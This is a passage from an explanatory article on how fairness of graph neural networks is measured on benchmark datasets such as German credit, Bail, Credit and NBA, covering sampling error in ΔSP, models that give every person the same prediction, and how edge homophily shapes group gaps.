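A measured gap of 7 points, like the MLP's, could therefore reflect a true gap of anywhere from zero to nearly 20 points. The GCN's gap of 36.7 points is far too large to be due to chance. Comparisons between debiasing methods with gaps of 2 and 5 points are common in this literature, but on the German dataset such a difference is very weak evidence that one method is fairer than the other.

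Repeating the training does not solve this if every run uses the same test clients. Averaging five runs reduces the effect of the random starting weights, but if the 78 women in the test set are unusual, they skew every run. The standard deviations that papers report may therefore leave out the larger source of error.

On Bail and Credit, a quarter of the data contains thousands of people, so the standard error is only about 1.5 points. On NBA, the test set has about 200 players, a quarter of them from overseas, and the standard error is about 8 points. An error that large is enough to explain the reversal between the original study and the rerun.

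### Models that give everyone the same prediction

Several models that Pérez-Peralta and colleagues tested on German had a ΔSP of exactly zero. The sensitive attribute was age instead of gender, and the edges linked each client to the ten most similar ones. Of the 250 test clients, 71.2 percent had good credit.

| German, by age | Accuracy | AUC | ΔSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairGNN | 71.2% | 50.0 | 0 |
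| NIFTY | 71.2% | 50.0 | 0 |
| GAT | 28.8% | 50.0 | 0 |
| Logistic regression | 71.2% | 77.1 | 0 |
| MLP | 76.8% | 78.9 | 18.1 |
| XGBoost | 77.2% | 80.1 | 11.7 |

FairGNN and NIFTY approved every client. The GAT refused every client, which was correct only for the 28.8 percent with bad credit. A model that gives everybody the same score has an AUC of exactly 50. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues acknowledge that most models on this dataset "collapse to the mode", the most common label.

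Logistic regression also approved everyone, even though it ranked clients fairly well, with an AUC of 77. Readers could immediately spot classifiers that give everyone the same prediction if papers reported the share of each group that receives a positive prediction, but many report only the difference between these shares.

The published correlation between age and credit implies a label gap of about 13 points, so an accurate model would have a nonzero ΔSP here. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees and ignores the edges, had the ΔSP closest to that gap and the highest accuracy in the table.

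On NBA, a GCN, a GAT and FairSIN also predicted that no player earned more than the median, which gave an accuracy of 61.4 percent and a ΔSP of zero. In the audit by Qian and colleagues, the FairGNN version with the highest validation AUC had a test AUC of 79.8, an F1 score of zero and no gap.

These failures then improve a method's average over several datasets. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues report an average ΔSP of 5.2 for FairGNN over five datasets, including the zero on German. Without German, the average would be 6.5.

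### What the edges connect

The five datasets in the audit also differ in what their edges represent and in how often an edge joins two people from the same group or with the same label. The figures in brackets are the rates expected by chance, given the sizes of the groups and classes.

| | Edges | Same group | Same label |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | similar records | 80% (57%) | 59% (58%) |
| Bail | similar records | 52% (50%) | 78% (53%) |
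| Credit | similar records | 96% (84%) | 74% (66%) |
| Occupation | who follows whom | 62% (50%) | 95% (56%) |
| Sport | who follows whom | 83% (50%) | 95% (50%) |

German stands out because its edges reveal much more about gender than about credit. In the 2024 benchmark by Dong and colleagues, DeepWalk, which uses only the edges, had an AUC of just 56.9 on German but a ΔSP of 10.4.

Among the three networks built from records, the GCN's gap is largest where sensitive homophily is furthest above chance (German) and smallest where it is barely above chance (Bail). One would expect this order if propagation strengthens proxies, but three datasets with three different traits are weak evidence. The German and Credit models also used the sensitive column itself. Occupation and Sport give cleaner evidence in this respect because their features come only from tweets.

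On Sport, 86 percent of the edges between players in the same sport join two players of the same race. If players followed others in their sport at random, the share would be 86 to 87 percent, because most players in each sport are of one race. High sensitive homophily on this dataset therefore does not mean that players choose whom to follow by race. Race and sport are so closely tied in these data that a model can hardly use one without the other.

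Qian and colleagues also altered the edges of the three record-based networks while leaving the people, features and labels as they were. This isolates the effect of edges better than any comparison between datasets:

| GCN | Same group | Same label | Accuracy | ΔSP | ΔEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, original | 80% | 59% | 71.5% | 36.7 | 28.8 |
| German, altered | 79% | 75% | 82.1% | 24.5 | 6.2 |
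| Bail, original | 52% | 78% | 84.5% | 7.4 | 4.3 |
| Bail, altered | 65% | 78% | 92.2% | 10.0 | 4.5 |
| Credit, original | 96% | 74% | 73.6% | 11.5 | 9.6 |
| Credit, altered | 95% | 94% | 82.6% | 16.9 | 24.3 |

Better edges made the GCN more accurate every time, but they narrowed the gaps on German and widened them on Credit, probably because different groups' edges improved. On German, the researchers removed 4,000 misleading edges between men with different credit labels and added 2,000 edges between women with the same label, so neighbours became more informative for both sexes. On Credit, the only change was to remove edges within the larger age group. Predictions for that group could improve a lot while those for the smaller group barely changed, and ΔEO more than doubled.

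(These altered networks are not realistic. The researchers chose which edges to add and remove by people's true labels, so a person's connections now partly give away the answer.)

The same mechanism can produce a gap even when both groups have practically the same share of positive labels, as in one of the synthetic networks that Qian and colleagues generated. There, the MLP's ΔSP is 1.8 and the GCN's is 11.0. Two people with negative labels are twice as likely to be connected in the first group as in the second. The GCN correctly classifies 95 percent of the negatives in the first group but only 79 percent in the second, so it gives the second group many more false positives. A single figure for sensitive homophily would not show this, because it does not separate the edges that help one group from those that help the other.

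Large gaps beyond the label gap also occur on networks with real connections. Sasaki built a network from the YAGO knowledge graph, using family ties such as parent and child as edges. The task is to predict whether a person works in the arts rather than in politics or education, and the groups are people from Western and non-Western countries. The label gap is only 2 points, but a plain GCN had a ΔSP of 24.4 and a ΔEO of 33.3. Sasaki did not train an MLP, so the benchmark can't be used to determine how much of these gaps came from the family ties and how much from the rest of each person's profile.
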